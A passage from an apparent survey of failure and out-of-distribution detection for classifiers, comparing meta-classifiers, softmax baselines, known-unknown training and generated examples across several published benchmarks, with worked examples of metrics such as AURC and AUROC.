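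Even a high correlation is of limited use to a developer with one CNN. A method with a high correlation can pick the better of several models for a new dataset, but it may still be unable to estimate how many of one model's accepted predictions are wrong. The datasets also contain only known classes, so the results don't apply directly to inputs from new classes.

### An alarm about a stream and a verdict on one input

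D3M judges a batch and a meta-classifier judges a single prediction, so both can be right even when they seem to disagree. When the 2,500 new-class inputs arrive, the CNN's error rate over all inputs rises from 5% to 24%, which justifies an alarm. But if the threshold rejects all of them, the accepted predictions are as reliable as before.

A batch alarm can also miss a rare but dangerous input. In a batch of 50, replacing one digit with a letter changes each disagreement rate by at most 2 percentage points, which may be well within the normal range. The alarm comes only after the whole batch has arrived, and the system may have acted on most of it by then.

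After an alarm, the most direct next step is to label a random sample of recent accepted predictions. A sample of 200 should contain about 3 errors if the error rate is still 1.6%, and about 23 if it has risen to 11.3%. If the developer labels a large enough sample from the new stream, including rejected inputs, Geifman and El-Yaniv's method can set a new threshold with a guarantee for that stream, as long as its mix of inputs doesn't change again. The new threshold may have to reject a large share of ordinary inputs, because the meta-classifier's scores still don't separate the 1,000 accepted new-class inputs from the 9,025 correct predictions accepted with them.

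## Do larger studies find the same weakness?

The 2018 experiment used very small CNNs and six kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) image. Later studies tested larger networks on photographs, medical images and text. They confirm that trained detectors often fail to beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In several cases, though, the detector was no better than the MSP even on in-distribution (ID) data, so the shift to OOD data was not the cause.

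### Scoring detectors on the classifier's failures

Jaeger and colleagues argue that papers on OOD detection have often measured the wrong thing. The papers usually say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they test how well a score separates unusual images from ordinary ones. Suppose a digit reader misreads an untidy 7 as a 1. The 7 is an ordinary image, so this test rewards a detector for accepting it, although the prediction is wrong. Under covariate shift, the test also requires someone to decide how dim a photograph must be to count as unusual. Jaeger and colleagues accept this test for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to check. When there is a classifier, they want detectors scored on how well they catch its errors.

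Jaeger and colleagues prefer a measure called AURC, which is the average error rate as predictions are accepted one at a time, from least to most suspicious. In the earlier example with six predictions, the two errors had suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and the correct predictions had 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The error rates after each step are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 and 2/6, which average 0.131. A perfect ranking would put both errors last, giving an AURC of 0.089. Jaeger and colleagues multiply AURC by 1,000, which makes these values 131 and 89.

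AURC also depends on how many mistakes the base classifier makes. Suppose a better classifier correctly classifies the input that scored 0.9, and all six scores stay the same. AURC then improves from 131 to 103, but AUROC falls from 87.5% to 60% because the easiest error to detect is gone. A method that alters the base classifier during training could therefore raise its AUROC by causing extra, easily detected mistakes.

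Jaeger and colleagues rank new-class images only against correctly classified ID images. The usual OOD test also includes ID errors and counts them as ordinary images, so a detector scores higher when it misses them. Counting them as errors would fix this, but the score would then partly measure how well the detector finds ordinary mistakes. Oberdiek and colleagues also left out ID errors in 2018, when they compared letters and photographs only with correctly classified digits.

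AURC values for new classes are high even for good detectors. If half the images belong to new classes, a perfect ranking still has an AURC of about 153, because the lower thresholds accept many new-class images. The values are therefore useful for comparing methods on the same test images, but not for comparing different sets of images.

### ConfidNet against the MSP

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image datasets and tests each under at least one kind of shift. It includes ConfidNet, the meta-classifier that estimates the probability of the true class. The table gives some of the results for a CNN, as AURC times 1,000, where lower is better:

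| Base classifier's data | Test images | MSP | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife) | ID | 62.3 | 143 |
| | New camera locations | 69.5 | 144 |
| | New classes | 217 | 214 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | ID | 10.1 | 5.04 |
| | Another hospital | 143 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| | Unseen subclasses | 230 | 232 |
| | Corrupted images | 289 | 290 |
| | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 312 | 321 |
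| | New classes from SVHN | 533 | 552 |
| | New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 285 |
| CIFAR-10 | ID | 5.62 | 5.32 |
| | Corrupted images | 93.0 | 88.8 |

ConfidNet did better than the MSP on ten of the 23 combinations of dataset and test images, worse on twelve and the same on one. Most of the differences were small.

ConfidNet trailed the MSP by the most on ordinary iWildCam photographs, where its AURC was more than twice the MSP's. In another part of the study, a CNN classified 76% of these photographs correctly. At that accuracy, random scores would have an AURC of about 240 and a perfect ranking about 31, so ConfidNet was slightly closer to random than to perfect. Moving to new camera locations raised ConfidNet's AURC by only 1 and the MSP's by 7, so someone who tested only the new locations might wrongly attribute the gap to the shift.

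(The near tie on iWildCam's new classes doesn't contradict this. For that test, Jaeger and colleagues trained a different classifier without 40% of the classes, and they left out ordinary errors.)

The CIFAR-100 results give some evidence of a weakness specific to new classes. ConfidNet trailed the MSP by 2.5 on ID images and by no more than that on unseen subclasses and corrupted images. Its deficit grew to 9 when the new classes came from CIFAR-10 and to 19 when they were house numbers from SVHN, but it led by 36 when they came from Tiny ImageNet. Its result on one set of new classes therefore did not reliably predict its result on another, just as the two kinds of noise gave very different results in 2018. However, ConfidNet was never as far behind on new classes as the small neural network had been on photographs.

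On CAMELYON, ConfidNet did better than the MSP both on ID slides and on slides from another hospital. This is fairly weak evidence for training a second model, because the results varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of the usual five.

They concluded that none of the published methods they tested beat simple softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. Two other methods that learn a confidence score, Deep Gamblers and one by DeVries and Taylor, also performed poorly, even on the kinds of data they were proposed for. The three methods are similar in purpose and design, but nobody had compared them before.

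This conclusion relies on two softmax baselines, the MSP and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times (50 here), each time with a random set of units switched off, and averages the softmax outputs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ConfidNet's AURC of 88.8 was better than the MSP's 93.0 but worse than dropout's 81.4. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than dropout, but dropout had a better AURC because it also made the base classifier more accurate. A developer who can't change the base classifier wouldn't get that gain in accuracy.

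New classes were the exception to the conclusion. When the new images came from an unrelated dataset, methods designed for OOD detection did best overall. One is the maximum logit, which uses the largest output before softmax. With Tiny ImageNet as the new classes for CIFAR-100, its AURC was 270, compared with 321 for the MSP. But on ordinary iWildCam photographs, the maximum logit had an AURC of 90.2, compared with 62.3 for the MSP, so switching to it would have made ordinary mistakes harder to find.

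Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the MSP look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities with 32-bit precision, and when a network is very confident, many of them round to exactly 1 and tie. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the MSP's AUROC for finding errors was 85.9% at 32 bits and 94.9% at 64 bits. A meta-classifier could seem to beat the MSP by nine points only because its own scores were not tied. The effect was marginal for their CNNs.

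### Medical images without a deliberate shift

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, studied only ordinary errors. They compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, ranging from low-resolution images of kidney cells to detailed photographs of retinas. ConfidNet did not consistently beat the MSP, and neither did any other score, including those from methods known for better OOD detection or calibration.

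Because the researchers tested no OOD inputs, they can't tell us how much worse ConfidNet would be under a shift. They do show that it may offer no advantage over the MSP without one. (One of the six datasets does contain a covariate shift, since its training and test slides come from different clinical centres.)

Bernhardt and colleagues avoided measures such as AURC because they depend on the accuracy of the base classifier, which is the reason Jaeger and colleagues prefer them. An ensemble, for example, can get a better risk-coverage curve than a single network just by making fewer mistakes, even if its confidence scores are no better at identifying them. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore used AUROC and, wherever possible, applied every score to the same classifier. They also trained all their networks with dropout, so that dropout training would not give some methods an advantage.

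AURC suits a developer choosing a whole system, while AUROC suits one whose base classifier is fixed, because it isolates the quality of the scores. The two studies used different measures and both found the MSP hard to beat, so that finding probably doesn't depend on the measure.

The MSP's AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but on most of them it still missed a large share of errors, even at a threshold that sent 20% of correct predictions to a person. Matching the MSP is therefore a low standard for a system that doctors would rely on.

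### A meta-classifier that beat the MSP

In one early experiment, a meta-classifier trained only on ID images did much better than the MSP, and it kept most of its advantage when new classes appeared. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, attached a linear probe to each of 17 layers of a ResNet trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each probe predicted the image's class from its layer alone, and the meta-classifier used all 170 class scores from the probes to predict whether the ResNet was right.

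The ResNet was trained on 30,000 images and the probes and meta-classifier on a separate 10,000, while another 10,000 were used for tuning. The ResNet had fewer training images than usual and was 90.4% accurate on the test set.

The OOD test mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with those of CIFAR-100, which has entirely different classes. Chen and colleagues then repeated everything with a random wrong label on 30% of the training images, to imitate careless labelling. The test labels remained correct. This reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 77.4%. The AUROCs were:

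| Training labels and test images | MSP | Boosted trees, final output only | Boosted trees, all probes | Logistic regression, all probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 88% |
| Clean labels, mixed pool | 89% | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| 30% wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | 74% | 80% | 88% | 87% |
| 30% wrong labels, mixed pool | 72% | 77% | 84% | 83% |

With clean labels, the best meta-classifier only matched the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Logistic regression trailed the MSP by three points on CIFAR-10 and by four on the mixed pool, so the new classes widened the gap by only one point. Chen and colleagues tried other forms of regularisation but couldn't explain the drop.

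With wrong labels, boosted trees beat the MSP by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and by 12 on the mixed pool. The mixed pool contains about 2,260 of the ResNet's ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10 as well as 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, so the meta-classifier's AUROC of 84% isn't a pure measure of how well it detects new classes. The pool's AUROC is the average for the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Working backwards gives about 83% for the meta-classifier on the CIFAR-100 images alone and about 72% for the MSP, so the meta-classifier still leads by about 11 points on new classes.

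The gain probably came from repairing a damaged signal, which helps whether or not an image belongs to a known class. With clean labels, the boosted trees relied mainly on the two highest class scores in the last layer. After training with wrong labels, they almost ignored that layer and used layers 12 to 16 instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that the last layer had become less reliable than the layers before it because it was directly exposed to the wrong labels.

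The experiment is less informative about inputs unlike the training data. CIFAR-100 contains the same sort of small photographs as CIFAR-10, so the probes' outputs may stay within the range they have on CIFAR-10. Nobody tested this meta-classifier on noise or drawings.

After training with wrong labels, Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that accepted 70% of the correct CIFAR-10 predictions. Among accepted predictions, 95% were right on CIFAR-10 but only 71% on the mixed pool. The corresponding figures for the MSP were 87% and 54%. These figures imply that about 19% of the CIFAR-100 images passed the meta-classifier's threshold, compared with about 38% for the MSP.

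Halving that share is a substantial improvement, and the ID data gave some reason to expect one. But nothing in the ID data indicated that the error rate among accepted predictions would rise from 5% to 29% when CIFAR-100 images made up half the pool.

### Ordinary errors and new classes favour different scores

The exception in FD-Shifts may mean that finding ordinary errors and finding new classes require different information. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested this with 22 scores, including the learned confidence outputs of ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, and DeVries and Taylor's method.

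They trained classifiers on four sets of small photographs and tested them on other datasets, such as house numbers, textures and scenes. They sorted these datasets into near, mid and far using distances in the feature space of CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space. In each setting, they used rank tests to find which scores were statistically tied for best. As in FD-Shifts, they tested for new classes by comparing OOD images only with correctly classified ID images.

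On CNNs, the leading scores changed with the task:

- For ordinary errors, the leaders were the MSP, similar scores based on class probabilities, and the learned confidence outputs.
- For near OOD images, they were mostly scores based on the raw logits, including the maximum logit.
- For mid and far OOD images, scores based on the geometry of the last layer's features became more competitive. Some of these measure how close an image's features are to the average for a class or to the boundary between classes.

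The learned confidence outputs were competitive on ID data, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not name them among the methods that consistently lead on new classes. This is better evidence of a weakness under shift than ConfidNet's results on iWildCam, because ConfidNet was already far behind on ID images there. But the MSP also dropped out of the leading group, so a trained confidence output and the MSP can be equally good at detecting ordinary errors and both be poor choices for new classes.

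The geometry-based scores don't need OOD examples either. They use ID images to learn where each class's features usually lie, which a standard correctness meta-classifier doesn't model. This helps identify unfamiliar images even when the base classifier is confident.

No single score performed best everywhere. For new classes, the best scores on vision transformers were mostly different from the best on CNNs, and were often based on how much of an image's features a simple model of the in-distribution features failed to reconstruct. A developer would therefore need a way to choose a score for a particular network before knowing what new inputs will arrive.

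Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose among scores using only in-distribution data. They took eight measurements of a trained network's last layer, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster, and used logistic regressions to predict which scores would be competitive. They trained these regressions on one CNN design, VGG-13, and tested them on another, ResNet-18.

For each ResNet, the regressions produced a shortlist of about eight of the 22 scores. The researchers measured the gap between the shortlist's best score and the best of all 22, using a measure related to AURC. On far OOD images the average gap was 0.50, compared with 2.57 for always using the strongest fixed score. Part of this improvement comes from picking the shortlist's best score in hindsight, which a developer without OOD data couldn't do. A random shortlist of the same size had a gap of 1.43, so the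 measurements helped, but by less than the comparison with a single fixed score suggests. On vision transformers and a collection of ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

The study also leaves covariate shift aside, apart from ordinary variation within the test sets, so its OOD rankings apply only to new classes.

### Correctness detectors for language models

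Researchers also train small detectors, or probes, to predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained a probe on each of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the other three. The AUROC was mostly 72–88% using the question alone and 75–93% using the answer as well. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes, tested them under increasingly large shifts, and found much poorer transfer. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best probes scored 0.63 on ID data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An untrained baseline, the probability the model gave its own answer, scored 0.57. The probe's score fell to 0.46 when it was trained on a range of other datasets, and to 0.26 when it was trained on a single other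 dataset for the same task. The baseline stayed at 0.57 because it needed no training data. On long answers, most probes were close to chance under any shift, and the baseline was close to chance throughout. The similarity of the tasks may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes transferred among factual-recall datasets but generally failed between those and biology or mathematics. Three of the four datasets in *DRIFT* contain open factual questions, so its results mostly describe transfer between similar tasks. The short-answer probe is the clearest case here of a weakness caused by the shift itself, because it beat the baseline on ID data and fell behind only when the data changed.

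## Does training on some out-of-distribution examples help with others?

Known unknowns are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs labelled as errors in a meta-classifier's training set. To be of much use, they must also help with kinds of OOD input that are absent from training, since nobody can collect every kind that might arrive. In several experiments they did, especially when the new kinds were similar to those in training. But the gains were often smaller than they first appear, and a good score that uses only in-distribution (ID) data sometimes did better.

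### Two hundred images of noise

In the second half of the 2018 experiment, Oberdiek and colleagues retrained their small neural network with a few OOD images. They first added 200 images of uniform noise to the 20,000 validation digits, then 200 CIFAR-10 photographs as well, and finally 200 Omniglot characters. Even the last training set was 97% digits. The table gives the AUROCs, with an asterisk where the training set included that kind of OOD image:

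| Images compared with correct digits | Entropy alone | Digits only | Noise added | Photographs also added | Omniglot also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified digits | 97.74% | 94.59% | 96.51% | 96.69% | 96.68% |
| Omniglot | 98.05% | 94.38% | 97.29% | 97.44% | 97.84%* |
| notMNIST | 95.41% | 85.90% | 93.22% | 94.49% | 94.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.24% | 81.19% | 96.27% | 99.12%* | 99.09%* |
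| Normal noise | 94.36% | 56.09% | 98.37% | 98.34% | 98.17% |
| Uniform noise | 94.31% | 86.77% | 94.22%* | 93.87%* | 94.42%* |
| All five OOD sets together | 96.04% | 80.55% | 95.49% | 96.36% | 96.64% |

Most of the improvement came from training on noise, which raised the AUROC on photographs by 15 points with no photographs in the training data. Across all five OOD sets, AUPR-Out rose from 75.64% to 89.38% with noise alone and to 91.55% with all three kinds of OOD examples, compared with 89.17% for entropy. The network also got better at finding misclassified digits, though it still trailed entropy by a point.

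Noise is easy to generate and needs no labelling, so Oberdiek and colleagues considered it a very promising addition. But they report, without figures, that normally distributed noise helped less than uniform noise and made the network worse at finding ordinary mistakes.

### How much of the gain was new

By the last run, only notMNIST and normal noise were still unseen. Normal noise is closely related to the uniform noise in the training set, and notMNIST's printed letters somewhat resemble Omniglot's handwritten characters. On notMNIST, the network still did slightly worse than entropy.

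The final network leads entropy by 0.6 points overall. That lead comes from normal noise, where it is 3.8 points ahead. On the other four sets, it is 0.2 points behind on average.

The run that added only uniform noise to the training data is a better test, because the network hadn't seen four of the five OOD sets. It beat entropy on normal noise but trailed it by 0.8 points on Omniglot, 2.2 on notMNIST and 3.0 on photographs. Adding noise therefore recovered most of the performance lost by training only on digits, but the network was still worse than entropy on the sets that didn't look like noise.

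The starting point was also one of the weakest meta-classifiers in the experiment. LASSO, trained only on digits, already had an AUROC of 99.23% on photographs and 93.86% on uniform noise. The final network, which was trained on examples of both, scored 99.09% and 94.42%. These gaps are too small to interpret, because entropy's AUROC differs by up to 0.8 points between the two sets of results. However, the network was clearly better on AUPR-Out for uniform noise, with 60% compared to LASSO's 48%.

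Oberdiek and colleagues also trained LASSO with the added images but left out its results because they were worse than the network's. It is therefore unclear whether known unknowns would have improved a meta-classifier that already worked well.

### How one kind of example affects another

Adding OOD images changes the probability that the meta-classifier estimates. Let e be the error rate on ID images with certain features. Let r be the density ratio at those features, multiplied by the number of OOD images per ID image in the training set. The probability of an error is then

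P(error | features) = (e + r) / (1 + r)

With 200 noise images and 20,000 digits, there are 0.01 noise images per digit. Suppose the CNN's error rate on digits, e, is 1%, and every noise image counts as an error. Where noise and digits have equal probability density, the ratio of noise images to digits, r, is 0.01 and the error probability is about 2%. Where the density of noise is 1,000 times higher, r is 10 and the error probability is 91%. Known unknowns therefore supply the density ratio missing from ID data, but only for the kinds of OOD example in the training set. If photographs have features that neither digits nor noise have, the training data still provide no information about them.

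The earlier example of rules that agree on every digit shows what can happen to such inputs. The rules computed a logit from the entropy E and the gradient norm G:

5 − 10E + k(10E − G)

Digits left k undetermined. Now add OOD images with E = 0.8 and G = 2, labelled as errors. Their logit is −3 + 6k, so fitting them pushes k down. The table shows the probability of a correct prediction for these images and for two unseen kinds:

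| | E | G | k = 2 | k = 0 | k = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known unknown | 0.8 | 2 | 99.99% | 5% | almost 0% |
| Unseen, low gradient for its entropy | 0.7 | 3 | 99.8% | 12% | almost 0% |
| Unseen, high gradient for its entropy | 0.2 | 8 | 0.01% | 95% | almost 100% |

Lowering k improves the rule on the first unseen kind, which differs from digits in the same direction as the known unknowns, but makes it worse on the second, which differs in the opposite direction.

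Adding both kinds to the training set wouldn't solve the problem for this rule. The logits of the first and last rows are −3 + 6k and 3 − 6k, which add up to zero, so the rule can't flag both. A model with a nonlinear decision boundary could. This may be why the neural network did better than LASSO once the training set contained several kinds of OOD image, although it had been far worse with digits alone.

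### Question answering across datasets

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this more systematically in language processing. They used BERT, a language model, to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and used five other question-answering datasets as OOD data.

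Their meta-classifier, or "calibrator", was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its seven features were the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one OOD dataset, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and a different OOD dataset. They repeated this for all 20 ordered pairs of OOD datasets. For comparison, they trained another version on 3,200 SQuAD questions, the same total.

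The table gives the average coverage, the share of questions the system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%:

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MSP, with BERT also trained on the known OOD data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Meta-classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Meta-classifier trained on SQuAD and known OOD data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
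| Perfect ranking of the original BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, training on known unknowns (OOD questions) helped on datasets absent from training, and it helped more when the questions were used to train the meta-classifier than when they were used to train BERT. But a meta-classifier trained on SQuAD alone achieved about 70% of the improvement over the MSP at 80% accuracy, which is one of the clearer cases of an ID-only meta-classifier beating the MSP on shifted data. When the meta-classifier used features from 30 runs of BERT with dropout, the benefit of the OOD questions shrank from 2.4 points to 1.6.

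The choice of dataset made a large difference. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets of web pages as passages, helped each other the most. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, also helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Kamath and colleagues also trained the meta-classifier on the same OOD dataset they tested it on. The area under its risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 17.87, compared with 18.47 after training with a different OOD dataset and 19.27 with SQuAD alone. On average, a different OOD dataset gave a little over half the improvement that the test dataset did.

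#### Labelling by correctness

These OOD questions are a case of covariate shift, since BERT answered between 18% and 48% of them correctly, depending on the dataset. Kamath and colleagues therefore labelled each OOD example by whether BERT's answer was right. They also trained an outlier detector with the same features and data, but labelled each example by the dataset it came from. Its coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, ten points below the MSP's. Labelling every OOD input as an error suits new-class shift, but here it would have taught the meta-classifier to reject many correct answers.

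The meta-classifier still had to tell the datasets apart to some extent. At an MSP of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on OOD questions, so a single MSP cut-off is too strict for one group or too lenient for the other. When the test questions were all from SQuAD or all OOD, the meta-classifier had almost no advantage over the MSP.

Passage length probably helped the meta-classifier tell the groups apart, because lengths vary a lot between datasets. Without that feature, coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. A meta-classifier that relies on length could do poorly on unfamiliar questions about passages of ordinary length.

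### Known unknowns of the wrong kind

Narasimhan and colleagues compared matched and mismatched OOD examples on images, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. One of their methods uses only ID data and combines the MSP with an OOD score based on the size of the network's internal features. The other trains the network with an extra output that learns to separate ID images from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, then uses that output to estimate the density ratio. Both methods are designed to reject ordinary mistakes and new classes together, though neither is a standard correctness meta-classifier.

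In the mismatched tests, the OOD images in the training mixture came from a set of 300,000 random images or from a dataset called Open Images. In the matched tests, they came from the same dataset as the test images. The figures below are error rates among accepted images, averaged over different rejection rates, with an accepted OOD image counting three times as much as an ID mistake. Lower is better:

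| OOD test images | Random images: ID-only / learned | Open Images: ID-only / learned | Matched: ID-only / learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.223 / 0.289 | 0.248 / 0.315 | 0.196 / 0.221 |
| Places365 (places) | 0.286 / 0.305 | 0.211 / 0.182 | 0.210 / 0.199 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.226 / 0.243 | 0.221 / 0.267 | 0.226 / 0.209 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.294 / 0.187 | 0.202 / 0.186 | 0.223 / 0.215 |
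| Textures | 0.241 / 0.249 | 0.232 / 0.292 | 0.318 / 0.218 |

The method that learned from OOD images lost seven of the ten mismatched comparisons. It won four of the five matched ones, and one of two further matched tests on other datasets. (The ID-only figures also vary between conditions, so only comparisons within a condition are meaningful.)

The matched method won more often, even though only 10% of its mixture was OOD, compared with 90% in the mismatched tests. Narasimhan and colleagues think the mismatch led to poor estimates of the density ratio, an explanation that fits the formula above.

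The learned method still beat the simplest alternative, the MSP, in all ten mismatched tests. Whether the OOD images seem worthwhile therefore depends on which ID-only method a developer would otherwise use, and that choice isn't straightforward either. A second ID-only method, with a different OOD score, was the best of all on SVHN, but its error rate on textures was about 0.46, much worse than the MSP's.

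### Unfamiliar objects on the road

Known unknowns can also change the base classifier. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) worked with a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes. They wanted it to have high entropy on objects outside those classes, such as debris on the road.

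They retrained it on street scenes mixed with images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, after removing those that contained any of the street classes. For pixels in the COCO images, with q classes, they used the loss

−(1/q) Σ log p(k)

which is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/q, so minimising it maximises the entropy. About one training image in eleven came from COCO.

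They then tested the network on LostAndFound, a set of street images with small obstacles, and on 30 street scenes from Fishyscapes with pasted-in objects. When they used entropy to find the pixels of unknown objects, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 46% to 76% on LostAndFound and from 28% to 81% on Fishyscapes. The accuracy of the original segmentation barely changed. A weaker network also improved, from 36% to 51% on LostAndFound and from 7% to 38% on Fishyscapes, but lost more of its segmentation accuracy.

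The test objects came from different datasets than the training objects, though some were of similar kinds. Chan and colleagues note that the test images include dogs, which share visual features with the cats in COCO. They also report that using unlabelled objects from the original street scenes as known unknowns, as other researchers had done, didn't generalise to the test sets, which they attribute to a lack of diversity.

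#### Removing false alarms

To catch more unknown objects, Chan and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold, which also produced thousands of false alarms. They then trained a logistic regression to predict whether each flagged region contained any part of an unknown object. Its features included the region's size, shape and average entropy. On LostAndFound, the numbers of errors were:

| Network and entropy threshold | Meta-classifier | False alarms | Missed objects | Total |
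|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.6 | No | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Retrained, 0.6 | No | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Retrained, 0.3 | No | 8,068 | 191 | 8,259 |
| Original, 0.3 | Yes | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Retrained, 0.3 | Yes | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Chan and colleagues emphasise the drop from 1,242 errors to 598. Most of that drop comes from the meta-classifier, since adding it to the original network and lowering the threshold cut errors to 714. In the retrained network, the meta-classifier removed 7,778 false alarms but caused 117 more missed objects.

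However, this part of the experiment doesn't test unknown unknowns. Chan and colleagues evaluated the meta-classifier by leave-one-out cross-validation, testing it on each LostAndFound region after training it on the others. The training regions therefore came from the same dataset as the test region, and probably showed the same kinds of obstacle. The meta-classifier might dismiss more real objects as false alarms if they were a new type of debris.

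Runtas and Petković (2024), in *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, replaced the logistic regression with a neural network of about 17,000 weights. At a threshold of 0.7, AUROC rose from 93.4% to 96.8% and the area under the precision-recall curve from 68% to 84%. In the 2018 experiment, the neural network did much worse than regularised regression on OOD images. The two results are compatible because Runtas and Petković also used leave-one-out testing on LostAndFound, so their training data resembled the test data. A flexible model has an advantage in that situation, but this comparison doesn't show how it performs when the test data differ from the training data.

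Runtas and Petković also examined which COCO images were useful. They retrained the street-scene network with images in which unknown objects covered at most 20% of the pixels, or with images in which they covered at least 80%. The area under the precision-recall curve was:

| COCO images used in retraining | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 25% |
| All | 75% | 64% |
| Objects cover at most 20% | 78% | 73% |
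| Objects cover at least 80% | 48% | 25% |

The second group barely helped by this measure, although both groups came from the same collection. Runtas and Petković suggest that objects help more when they have clear boundaries and stand apart from each other, as obstacles on a road often do. They report the best of many training runs for each group, so the figures are optimistic.

### Generated examples

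A developer who has no suitable OOD images could generate some. In 2018 Oberdiek and colleagues proposed adding artificial samples, labelled as errors, to the meta-classifier's training set. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) used generated images to train the base classifier instead.

UQGAN uses a generative adversarial network, which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Given a class, such as "cat", the generator produces images that resemble that class but that the classifier can still tell apart from it. The aim is to surround each class with such images. The classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so unlike a softmax classifier, it can reject all of them.

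The experiments used half the classes of each dataset as ID data. The OOD images were the other half together with several unrelated datasets. The table compares the AUROC for detecting them with that of the same kind of classifier trained without generated images, and with an "oracle" trained on real images from the OOD datasets in the test:

| ID dataset | Without generated images | UQGAN | Oracle |
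|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 86.5% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.0% | 80.1% | 92.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.2% | 79.3% | 95.8% |

On the three photograph datasets, generated images closed between 57% and 74% of the gap to the oracle. This is strong support for synthetic examples, with one reservation. The researchers never trained UQGAN on real OOD images, but they compared settings by performance on the same OOD datasets that they used in the final tests, and the settings they adopted largely match the best ones in that comparison. Someone with no OOD images would have to choose settings without this information.

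Better OOD detection also didn't guarantee better detection of ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-100, UQGAN's AUROC for finding them was 73.6%, compared with 81.2% for the entropy of a standard softmax classifier with about the same accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 71.9% and 79.4%. Adding Monte Carlo dropout closed most of these gaps.

### Holding out whole kinds

If a developer pools several kinds of OOD image and splits the pool at random, every kind appears in both training and testing, so the result measures performance on known unknowns. To measure performance on unknown unknowns, the developer has to leave an entire kind out of training, test on that kind, and repeat this for each other kind.

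In the 2018 results, the network's AUROC on photographs was 99.1% when its training set included 200 of them and 96.3% when noise was the only known unknown. The share of pairs in the wrong order was about four times as high in the second case. The network was clearly worse than entropy on photographs when it had not trained on any, but a developer who had only the first figure would conclude that the two were about equally good.

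It isn't always obvious what counts as a separate kind. Holding out normal noise is an easy test if the training set contains uniform noise, as is holding out SearchQA if the training set contains TriviaQA. A stricter test would hold out both members of each pair. The developer should also choose the features, settings and threshold without using the held-out data.

The number of kinds of out-of-distribution images matters more than the number of images. Two hundred thousand images of noise would show only how the meta-classifier handles noise. Suppose it fails badly on a fifth of the kinds it will meet, and the developer tests it on five of those kinds, chosen at random. The chance that all five tests look fine is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 20 kinds, it falls to about 1%. Even these figures assume a random draw, but developers can only choose from the kinds they have thought of and been able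 to collect.

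## How far can in-distribution data alone be made to go?

A developer with no suitable out-of-distribution (OOD) examples can still use more of the information in the in-distribution (ID) images. A standard correctness meta-classifier ignores how common an input's features are, but an input with rare features deserves some suspicion even if the base classifier is confident. Several methods therefore combine a confidence score, usually the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which deals with ordinary mistakes, with a typicality score, which measures how much the input resembles ID data. Fitting the typicality score requires no OOD examples.

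The optimal rejection rule depends on the in-distribution error probability and the density ratio. A typicality score reflects only the in-distribution density in that ratio.

### Multiplying the scores or adding them

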